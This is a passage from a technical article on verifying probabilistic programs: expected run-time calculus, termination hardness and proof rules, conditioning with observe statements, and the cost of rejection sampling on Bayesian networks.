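The doubling program takes 9 steps on average. (The 2016 paper gives 5 steps for the loop, but that is the figure for the plain coin loop. The extra assignment makes it 7, and the two assignments before the loop add 2.) The countdown takes 1 + 2x steps from any positive whole number x. Running the doubling program and then the countdown takes infinitely many steps on average. The equation that links ert and wp gives the total as 9 plus the expected value of 1 + 2x after the doubling. With probability 1/2ᵏ there are k flips and x ends at 2ᵏ, so every k contributes 1 to the expected value of x, and the sum is infinite. The average time measured over a million test runs would still always be finite.

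### An error in the random-walk proof

The calculus should be able to derive that the random walk's run-time is infinite, and the 2016 paper included a proof. Johannes Hölzl tried to reproduce the proof that same year in *Formalising Semantics for Expected Running Time of Probabilistic Programs*, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step. One equation in the 2016 paper's appendix did not hold, because for n = 0 and x = 1 its left side is 3 and its right side is infinity.

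Including infinity in the formula was a conceptual mistake, because each guess in the sequence has to stay below the number of steps the loop takes in some fixed number of passes, which is finite. The corrected version, from November 2017, uses a far more complicated invariant built from binomial coefficients. From any positive x, its values grow at least as fast as the harmonic numbers, which have no upper limit. The run-time is therefore infinite, and the theorem still holds.

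Hölzl instead used equations for the average time between two points, much like the equation for h above. One step required him to reason about individual runs of the walk, and he concluded that invariants of this type seemed not to be enough for verifying run-times. The 2017 correction shows that they are enough in this case, and the 2016 paper had proved that an exact sequence exists for every loop. However, that theorem does not help in finding a readable one.

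Besides the walk, his formalisation defines both ert and the step-by-step Markov model and proves that they agree. It also includes the coupon collector, where his result, 2 + 4N + 2N · H(N), is the same number in a different form. According to Kaminski and colleagues' 2020 chapter, he also verified the rules for bounding loops.

The episode is good evidence for checking paper proofs by machine. The program has only two lines, yet the error got past the paper's four authors and its reviewers. According to RWTH Aachen University, the paper won a best-paper award at ETAPS 2016, a large European software conference.

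### How hard termination is

Before they had the calculus, Kaminski and Katoen worked out how difficult the two termination questions are (*On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, 2015). No algorithm can answer either question correctly in every case. The same is true of the halting problem, but undecidable problems differ in difficulty.

Whether an ordinary program halts on a given input is semi-decidable, because if it does halt, running it will eventually show this. Running a probabilistic program can't confirm almost-sure termination in the same way, even when the program has that property. One can calculate that a program has stopped with probability 0.999 after a million steps, but the remaining 0.001 may never shrink to zero. A program terminates almost surely if, for every positive tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the probability that it is still running is below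 that tolerance.

This has the same form as halting on all inputs, where for every input there has to be a number of steps within which the program halts. The two problems are equally hard. One direction is easy to show by starting an ordinary program with a line that draws its input at random, with every input possible. The new program stops with probability one exactly when the original halts on every input.

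The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how many alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" they need in front of a statement a computer can check. Π₂ stands for a "for every" block followed by a "there is" block, and Σ₂ for the reverse order.

| Question | On one input | On all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does an ordinary program halt? | Σ₁ | Π₂ |
| Does a probabilistic program stop with probability one? | Π₂ | Π₂ |
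| Is its expected run-time finite? | Σ₂ | Π₃ |

Almost-sure termination is no harder to decide for all inputs than for one, because "for every input" joins a "for every" already at the front of the definition. A program has a finite expected run-time on one input if there is a bound such that, for every number of steps, the average run-time counted up to that point stays below it. Putting "for every input" before "there is" adds a third block of quantifiers, so positive almost-sure termination is strictly harder to decide for all inputs than for one.

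On a single input, positive almost-sure termination is in Σ₂ and almost-sure termination is in Π₂. These classes are on the same level, and neither problem reduces to the other, so it isn't quite right to call the positive version easier, as people sometimes do. The problems differ in which answers a search could find with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem. Trying the bounds 1, 2, 3, … would eventually confirm any finite expected run-time, and trying smaller and smaller tolerances would eventually detect any program that does not terminate almost surely.

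### Proving termination anyway

Results like these rule out only a single algorithm that handles every program. Individual programs can still be verified, and people have been proving ordinary programs correct for decades under the same restriction.

Termination is decidable for some useful classes of programs. *Computing Expected Runtimes for Constant Probability Programs* (2019) gives a procedure for random-walk programs, in which every pass through a loop changes a quantity by amounts with fixed probabilities. The procedure decides whether such a program stops with probability one and whether its expected run-time is finite. Apart from trivial cases and loops that can jump straight to the end, both answers depend on the average change per pass. If this change moves the quantity towards stopping, the expected run-time is finite. If it is zero, as in the symmetric walk, the program stops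 with probability one but its expected run-time is infinite. If it moves the quantity away from stopping, the program may never stop.

In one example, a tortoise starts 30 places ahead of a hare and advances one place per round. The hare stays put half the time and otherwise jumps 0 to 10 places, with each distance equally likely. The tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 places per round on average, so the expected number of rounds until the hare overtakes it is finite, between 20 and 26.

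Outside such classes, someone has to supply a certificate that a person or a solver can check. One older kind is a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount on average in every pass. This implies a finite expected run-time, so it cannot prove that the symmetric walk terminates. The ert calculus cannot prove this either, because an infinite expected run-time does not show whether the walk terminates.

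McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and Katoen published a rule for such programs at POPL in 2018. The user gives a non-negative quantity V that is positive as long as the loop runs, and checks two things:

- One pass never increases V on average.
- From any state where V = v, one pass lowers V by at least d(v) with probability at least p(v). Both d and p must be positive everywhere, and neither may grow as v grows.

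For the random walk, V is x. Its average change is zero, and it falls by 1 with probability 1/2, so d = 1 and p = 1/2 suffice. The proof takes two lines, whereas the invariant for the walk's run-time needed binomial coefficients.

The walk illustrates why the rule is sound. Since x doesn't grow on average, the chance that the walk ever reaches a ceiling H above its starting point of 10 is at most 10/H. The chance that it stays between 0 and H forever is zero, because H moves down in a row would end it and it keeps getting new chances to make them. So it stops with probability at least 1 − 10/H, which is 99 percent for H = 1,000. Since H can be as large as we like, the walk stops with probability 1. For other programs, the conditions on d and p keep the chance of progress below any ceiling from shrinking toward zero.

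In 2025 Rupak Majumdar and V. R. Sathiyanarayana published rules that are also relatively complete. Their certificate has two parts, one measuring the distance to termination and one limiting how far that distance can grow. Every program of the kind they consider that stops with probability one has such a certificate, expressible in the language of arithmetic. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because no algorithm can find or check every such certificate. At POPL 2026 they and colleagues extended the approach to randomised distributed algorithms, where termination also depends on a scheduler treating the participants fairly. They built the extension on Caesar, and it covers consensus protocols with faulty participants.

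The objection still partly applies when nobody can think of the certificate. Kaminski and colleagues report that they could usually guess an invariant after unrolling a loop a few times, but their examples were textbook algorithms of a dozen lines or fewer. A tool that Van Chan Ngo and colleagues built in 2018 partly addresses this by finding polynomial bounds on expected run-times automatically. They used ert to prove that these bounds are sound.

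## Conditioning on data and the cost of sampling

When an observe instruction discards the runs that contradict the data, the probabilities of the surviving runs grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. (An assertion in ordinary code also stops a run that fails a test, but it leaves the other probabilities alone.)

Inside a loop, observe can have surprising effects. In an example from *Conditioning*, a chapter of Kaminski's 2019 thesis, a program rolls a die until it gets a 6, and observes after every roll that the number is even. The average number of rolls is 1.5, not the 3 it would be with a three-sided die marked 2, 4 and 6. An odd number removes the whole run, not only the last roll, so long runs rarely survive. The probability that a run reaches its first 6 on roll k without any odd numbers is (1/3)ᵏ⁻¹ · 1/6. Over all k these probabilities add up to 1/4, and the average of k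 among the surviving runs is 1.5.

### Carrying a pair backwards

Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues (2015), in *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming*, extended the wp calculus to programs with observe. Katoen and McIver were both on the team. Their worked example is:

```
x :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨1⟩;
if (x = 1) { y :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨2⟩ }
else       { y :≈ 4/5·⟨0⟩ + 1/5·⟨3⟩ };
observe (y = 0)
```

They ask for the average of 10 + x over the runs that pass the observation. The calculation starts at the bottom of the program with the pair (10 + x, 1). The first entry becomes the average of 10 + x with failed runs counted as 0, and the second becomes the probability of not failing.

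- The observe line multiplies both entries by [y = 0].
- If x is 1, then y ends at 0 half the time, which gives 1/2 · (10 + x, 1). Otherwise the factor is 4/5.
- The first line sets x to 0 half the time, which contributes 1/2 · 4/5 · (10, 1) = (4, 2/5). The other half contributes 1/2 · 1/2 · (11, 1) = (11/4, 1/4). The sum is (27/4, 13/20).

Dividing the first entry by the second gives 135/13, or about 10.38. The average would be 10.5 without the observation. Observing y = 0 lowers it because y = 0 is more likely when x is 0.

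The division must come last. Dividing inside each branch would give 10 and 11, and mixing those equally gives 10.5 again, as if there were no data. The second entry records how much weight each branch has lost. It also handles branches that lose all their runs, since the pair (0, 0) adds nothing, whereas 0/0 is undefined.

In the rule for loops, the first entry follows wp and the second follows the weakest liberal preexpectation, wlp, which assigns the value 1 to runs that never end. The conditional average of f is therefore wp⟦C⟧(f) divided by wlp⟦C⟧(1). The denominator is the probability that no observation fails. Jansen and colleagues proved that this quotient equals the conditional average payoff in the program's Markov model.

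They applied it to Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between random members before one of them delivers it to a server. Each member forwards the message with probability p and otherwise delivers it, and a fraction c of the members are spies. Given that at most k hand-overs take place before delivery, the message avoids every spy with probability

(1 − c)(1 − p) · (1 − (p(1 − c))ᵏ) / ((1 − p(1 − c)) · (1 − pᵏ))

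With p = 0.8, c = 0.1 and k = 5, that is about 77 percent, compared with 64 percent without a limit on hand-overs. One formula covers every k, but the team had to work out the loop's fixed points by hand.

### Which runs count when some never end

Not everyone divides by wlp. The disagreement shows up in programs that may run forever, such as this one, where `diverge` stands for an endless loop:

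```
diverge [1/2] {
    x :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨1⟩;
    y :≈ 1/2·⟨0⟩ + 1/2·⟨1⟩;
    observe (x = 0 or y = 0)
}
```

The probability that y ends at 0 depends on whether runs that never end count as surviving the observation. Half of all runs never end. The other half splits into four cases with probability 1/8 each, and the observation removes the case x = y = 1. In two of the three remaining cases y is 0, which gives a total of 1/4. The answer is (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7 if endless runs count as surviving and (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3 if they don't. R2, a probabilistic language that Aditya Nori and others published in 2014, divides by 3/8.

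| Quotient | Result | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wp / wlp | 2/7 | How likely is the program to stop with y = 0, given that no observation fails? |
| wp / wp (R2) | 2/3 | How likely is y = 0, given that the program stops and no observation fails? |
| wlp / wlp | 6/7 | How likely is the program to stop with y = 0 or run forever, given that no observation fails? |

The remaining combination, wlp divided by wp, gives 2, which is not a probability. If a program stops with probability one and some of its runs satisfy the observations, all the quotients are equal.

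Jansen and colleagues prefer the first quotient because it leaves programs without observe unchanged. For example, a program that sets x to 2 half the time and otherwise runs forever has a wp of 1 for x. Dividing by wlp still gives 1, because no observation can fail. R2's rule gives 2, although the program contains nothing to condition on. Kaminski adds a practical reason in *Conditioning*. An upper bound on a quotient needs a lower bound on its denominator. Checking one pass through a loop is enough to establish that lower bound for wlp, but for wp the user also has to meet side conditions about termination.

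R2's answer of 2/3 is still sensible as a description of the results an analyst would receive. Suppose she runs the program above and restarts it whenever an observation fails. She gets y = 0 with probability 2/7, y = 1 with probability 1/7, and never gets an answer with probability 4/7. If she also restarts runs that take too long, 2/3 of her results will be y = 0. The Aachen number describes the program itself, including the runs that never end. That seems better for verification, since a program that often hangs shouldn't be judged acceptable just because its rare answers are good.

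Some programs have no conditional average under either definition. One example is a loop that repeatedly flips a coin, observes heads each time, and stops only on tails. The only run that satisfies every observation never ends, and its probability is zero. After n passes the pair is (0, 1/2ⁿ), which tends to (0, 0), so the quotient is undefined. An endless loop without observations gives (0, 1) and hence a conditional average of 0, whereas R2's rule again gives 0/0.

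### Choices without probabilities

Non-deterministic choice causes a problem that no choice of denominator can fix. In this program, simplified from the proof by Jansen and colleagues, an adversary picks one of the two options around `or` and wants the average of x to be as small as possible:

```
x := 1 [1/2] {
    x := 2   or   { observe (false) [1/2] x := 2.1 }
}
```

If the choice is considered alone, the adversary should pick the left option, which gives 2. The right option gives 2.1, because the half of its runs that fail the observation are discarded. In the whole program, however, the adversary should pick the right option, which gives an average of (1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2.1) / (3/4), or about 1.37, while the left gives 1.5. Discarding half of the right option's runs gives more weight to the other branch, where x is 1.

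A calculus that works rule by rule must resolve the choice using only the two options, but here the better option depends on another branch of the program. Jansen and colleagues proved that no such calculus can exist, even one that tracks more than a pair of values, if each choice must resolve to one of its options. The Markov model still defines the right answer. The lack of such a calculus matters more for protocols, where non-determinism represents an unknown scheduler, than for statistical models, which seldom use non-determinism.

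### Getting rid of observe

For programs without non-deterministic choice, Jansen and colleagues give two ways to remove observe statements altogether. One moves them up through the program and adjusts the probabilities on the way. The example with 10 + x turns into:

```
x :≈ 8/13·⟨0⟩ + 5/13·⟨1⟩;  y := 0
```

The average of 10 + x is now 10 · 8/13 + 11 · 5/13, which is 135/13 as before. The method also gives the probability that the original program passes its observation, which is 13/20.

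The other way is to start again after a failure. The new program saves the initial values, runs the old one, and sets a flag if an observation fails. While the flag is set, the program skips any inner loops so a failed run can't get stuck. It then restores the initial values and repeats until a run passes. For a program that flips a biased coin twice and observes that the results differ, the restart version simplifies to von Neumann's loop for getting a fair coin.

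The translation also works in reverse, from loops of this kind to observe statements. Von Neumann's loop becomes two coin flips and an observation. The probability of ending with x = 0 is then p(1 − p) divided by 2p(1 − p), or 1/2, and calculating it doesn't require a loop invariant.

### How long a sampler takes

Rejection sampling means starting again until a run matches the data. It is the simplest way to draw samples from a Bayesian network with evidence, but it can be very slow when the evidence is unlikely. In 2018, Batz and colleagues used the ert calculus to work out how long it takes on average to get one valid sample.

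They write the network as a program and repeat it until every observed variable has its observed value. Each pass overwrites all the variables before using them, so nothing carries over from the previous pass. (A loop that counts passes lacks this property, because the counter carries over.) Every pass therefore has the same probability q of success and the same average run-time, and the average number of passes is 1/q.

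For a `while` loop with a single assignment, each pass costs one step for the check and one for the assignment, and there is one final check. If the loop condition holds at the start, the total is 1 + 2/q. With q = 1/2 this is 5, the run-time of the fair-coin loop. The network programs test the condition only after each pass, so their run-time is

(1 + average cost of one pass) / q

Both unknowns come from applying ert and wp to the loop body, which contains no loops. That makes the whole calculation mechanical.

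One of their examples is a four-node network about an exam, in which a student is well prepared with probability 0.3. With good preparation as the evidence, one pass takes 7.04 steps on average and the check at its end takes one more, so a valid sample takes 8.04/0.3 = 26.8 steps on average. The paper gives 23.47, which is 7.04/0.3 and omits the check.

Batz and colleagues then ran a prototype on networks from a public repository, using one processor core and at most 8 gigabytes of memory. They picked the evidence at random. Some of the results were:

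| Network | Nodes | Observed nodes | Expected steps for one sample | Time to compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hailfinder (severe weather) | 56 | 9 | 9.0 million | 0.46 s |
| win95pts (printer faults) | 76 | 3 | 430,000 | 0.36 s |
| win95pts | 76 | 17 | 1.1 · 10¹⁵ | 61.73 s |
| munin (nerve and muscle disorders) | 1,041 | 3 | 18 million | 1.37 s |
| munin | 1,041 | 9 | 1.8 · 10¹⁶ | 1.79 s |
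| munin | 1,041 | 10 | 1.2 · 10¹⁸ | 65.64 s |
| hepar2 (liver disorders) | 70 | 2 | none | out of memory |

To convert steps into time, they wrote the printer network as a Java program and measured about 9.7 million steps per second. At that speed, one sample with 17 observed nodes takes 3.6 years on average. For a different set of 13 observed nodes, the prototype calculated in 0.32 seconds that one sample would take about 4.3 million years on average, or roughly 10²¹ steps. Variable elimination, an exact method that sums out one quantity at a time, solved the same case almost instantly.

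Batz and colleagues recommend such estimates for deciding whether to sample at all. For i.i.d. loops, the estimate can be computed automatically, but this can still take a lot of computation. The denominator q is the probability of the evidence, and computing it is also the hard part of exact inference. A user who has q is already close to the exact answer and has less need of a sampler. The failure on hepar2, with only two observed nodes, is consistent with this, since difficulty depends on how the network is connected and which nodes are observed, not just on size. The study is more convincing as a demonstration of automation, since the calculus gave exact run-times for a network of 1,041 nodes without human help.

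The figures also apply only to rejection sampling. Stan and many other systems use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through the possible values and doesn't restart each time the data fail to match. Its running time depends on how quickly it explores those values, which q does not measure. Importance sampling gives runs different weights, and its basic form keeps every run. Batz and colleagues write that virtually all its variants still rely on rejection sampling, which therefore seems too strong.

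### Measurements and real models

Plain rejection sampling fails for most statistical models because they contain real-valued quantities. If someone's measured height is 171.3 cm, the chance that a continuous simulation produces exactly that number is zero. Systems like Stan instead weight each possibility by how well it fits the data. A program can simulate a weight w between 0 and 1 by drawing u uniformly from that range and observing u ≤ w.

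The calculus can in principle handle continuous draws by replacing sums with integrals, but a solver then has to reason about those integrals. Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, call checking loop invariants "extremely challenging" in this setting. They avoid the integrals by using Riemann sums, which cut the range of each draw into slices and take the integrand's highest or lowest value in each.

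In an example from Batz and colleagues, a program draws a random point in the unit square and adds 1 to a counter if the point lies within distance 1 of the corner at the origin. The counter grows by π/4 on average, about 0.785. Cutting each side into 16 slices gives 256 small squares, of which 214 touch the quarter circle and 183 lie entirely inside it, so the average is between 0.715 and 0.836. Batz and colleagues prove the slightly looser upper bound 0.85 this way. They then use an invariant to show that a loop drawing M points has an expected count of at most 0.85 · M for every M.

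To show that the highest value in a slice is at most 0.85, say, the solver only has to show that no value in the slice exceeds 0.85. It doesn't have to find the highest value. For programs without loops, finer slices bring both bounds arbitrarily close to the true value, under mild conditions. With loops, upper bounds can stay far from the true value. One example program draws a number between 0 and 1 and then searches for a fraction equal to it, stopping if it finds one. It stops with probability zero, because almost all real numbers are irrational. But every slice contains a fraction, so taking the highest value in each slice gives an upper bound of 1, however thin the slices are.

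Caesar can use this method. Its input language, HeyVL, has built-in sampling from discrete distributions. Schröer and colleagues list continuous distributions among the features that users encode with extra verification statements. Caesar also has an annotation for conditional averages. The Riemann method directly supports only the uniform distribution. Users can get other distributions by transforming a uniform draw, but the transformation formula for the normal distribution falls outside the class for which the solver is guaranteed to give an answer.

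For models whose variables are whole numbers, generating functions offer exact answers. A generating function stores a whole distribution in one formula, with the probability of k as the coefficient of Xᵏ. The number of flips until a fair coin first lands heads has the generating function

X/2 + X²/4 + X³/8 + … = X / (2 − X)

Conditioning on an odd number of flips keeps only the odd powers of X, which gives 2X/(4 − X²). At X = 1 this is 2/3, the probability of an odd number. Dividing by 2/3 gives 3X/(4 − X²), so one flip has probability 3/4, three have 3/16, and so on. The derivative at X = 1 is the conditional average number of flips, 5/3.

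Lutz Klinkenberg, Katoen and others built the tool Prodigy on this idea and published it in 2024. It does the algebra automatically for programs without loops. For a loop, the user can supply a simpler loop-free program, and Prodigy checks that the two produce the same distribution. This gives the entire distribution instead of a single average, but someone still has to find the simpler program.

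Most Stan models still cannot be verified this way. VERIPROB's translation from Stan into HeyVL was only a prototype, and a full translation would not remove the mathematical obstacles. In a regression with ten unknown coefficients, normal distributions and several thousand rows of data, the normal distributions fall outside the guaranteed class. Even with uniform distributions, 16 slices for each coefficient would produce about 10¹² combinations. Each row of data also has to appear in the program, and Batz and colleagues expect data sets of that size to be too large for current solvers.
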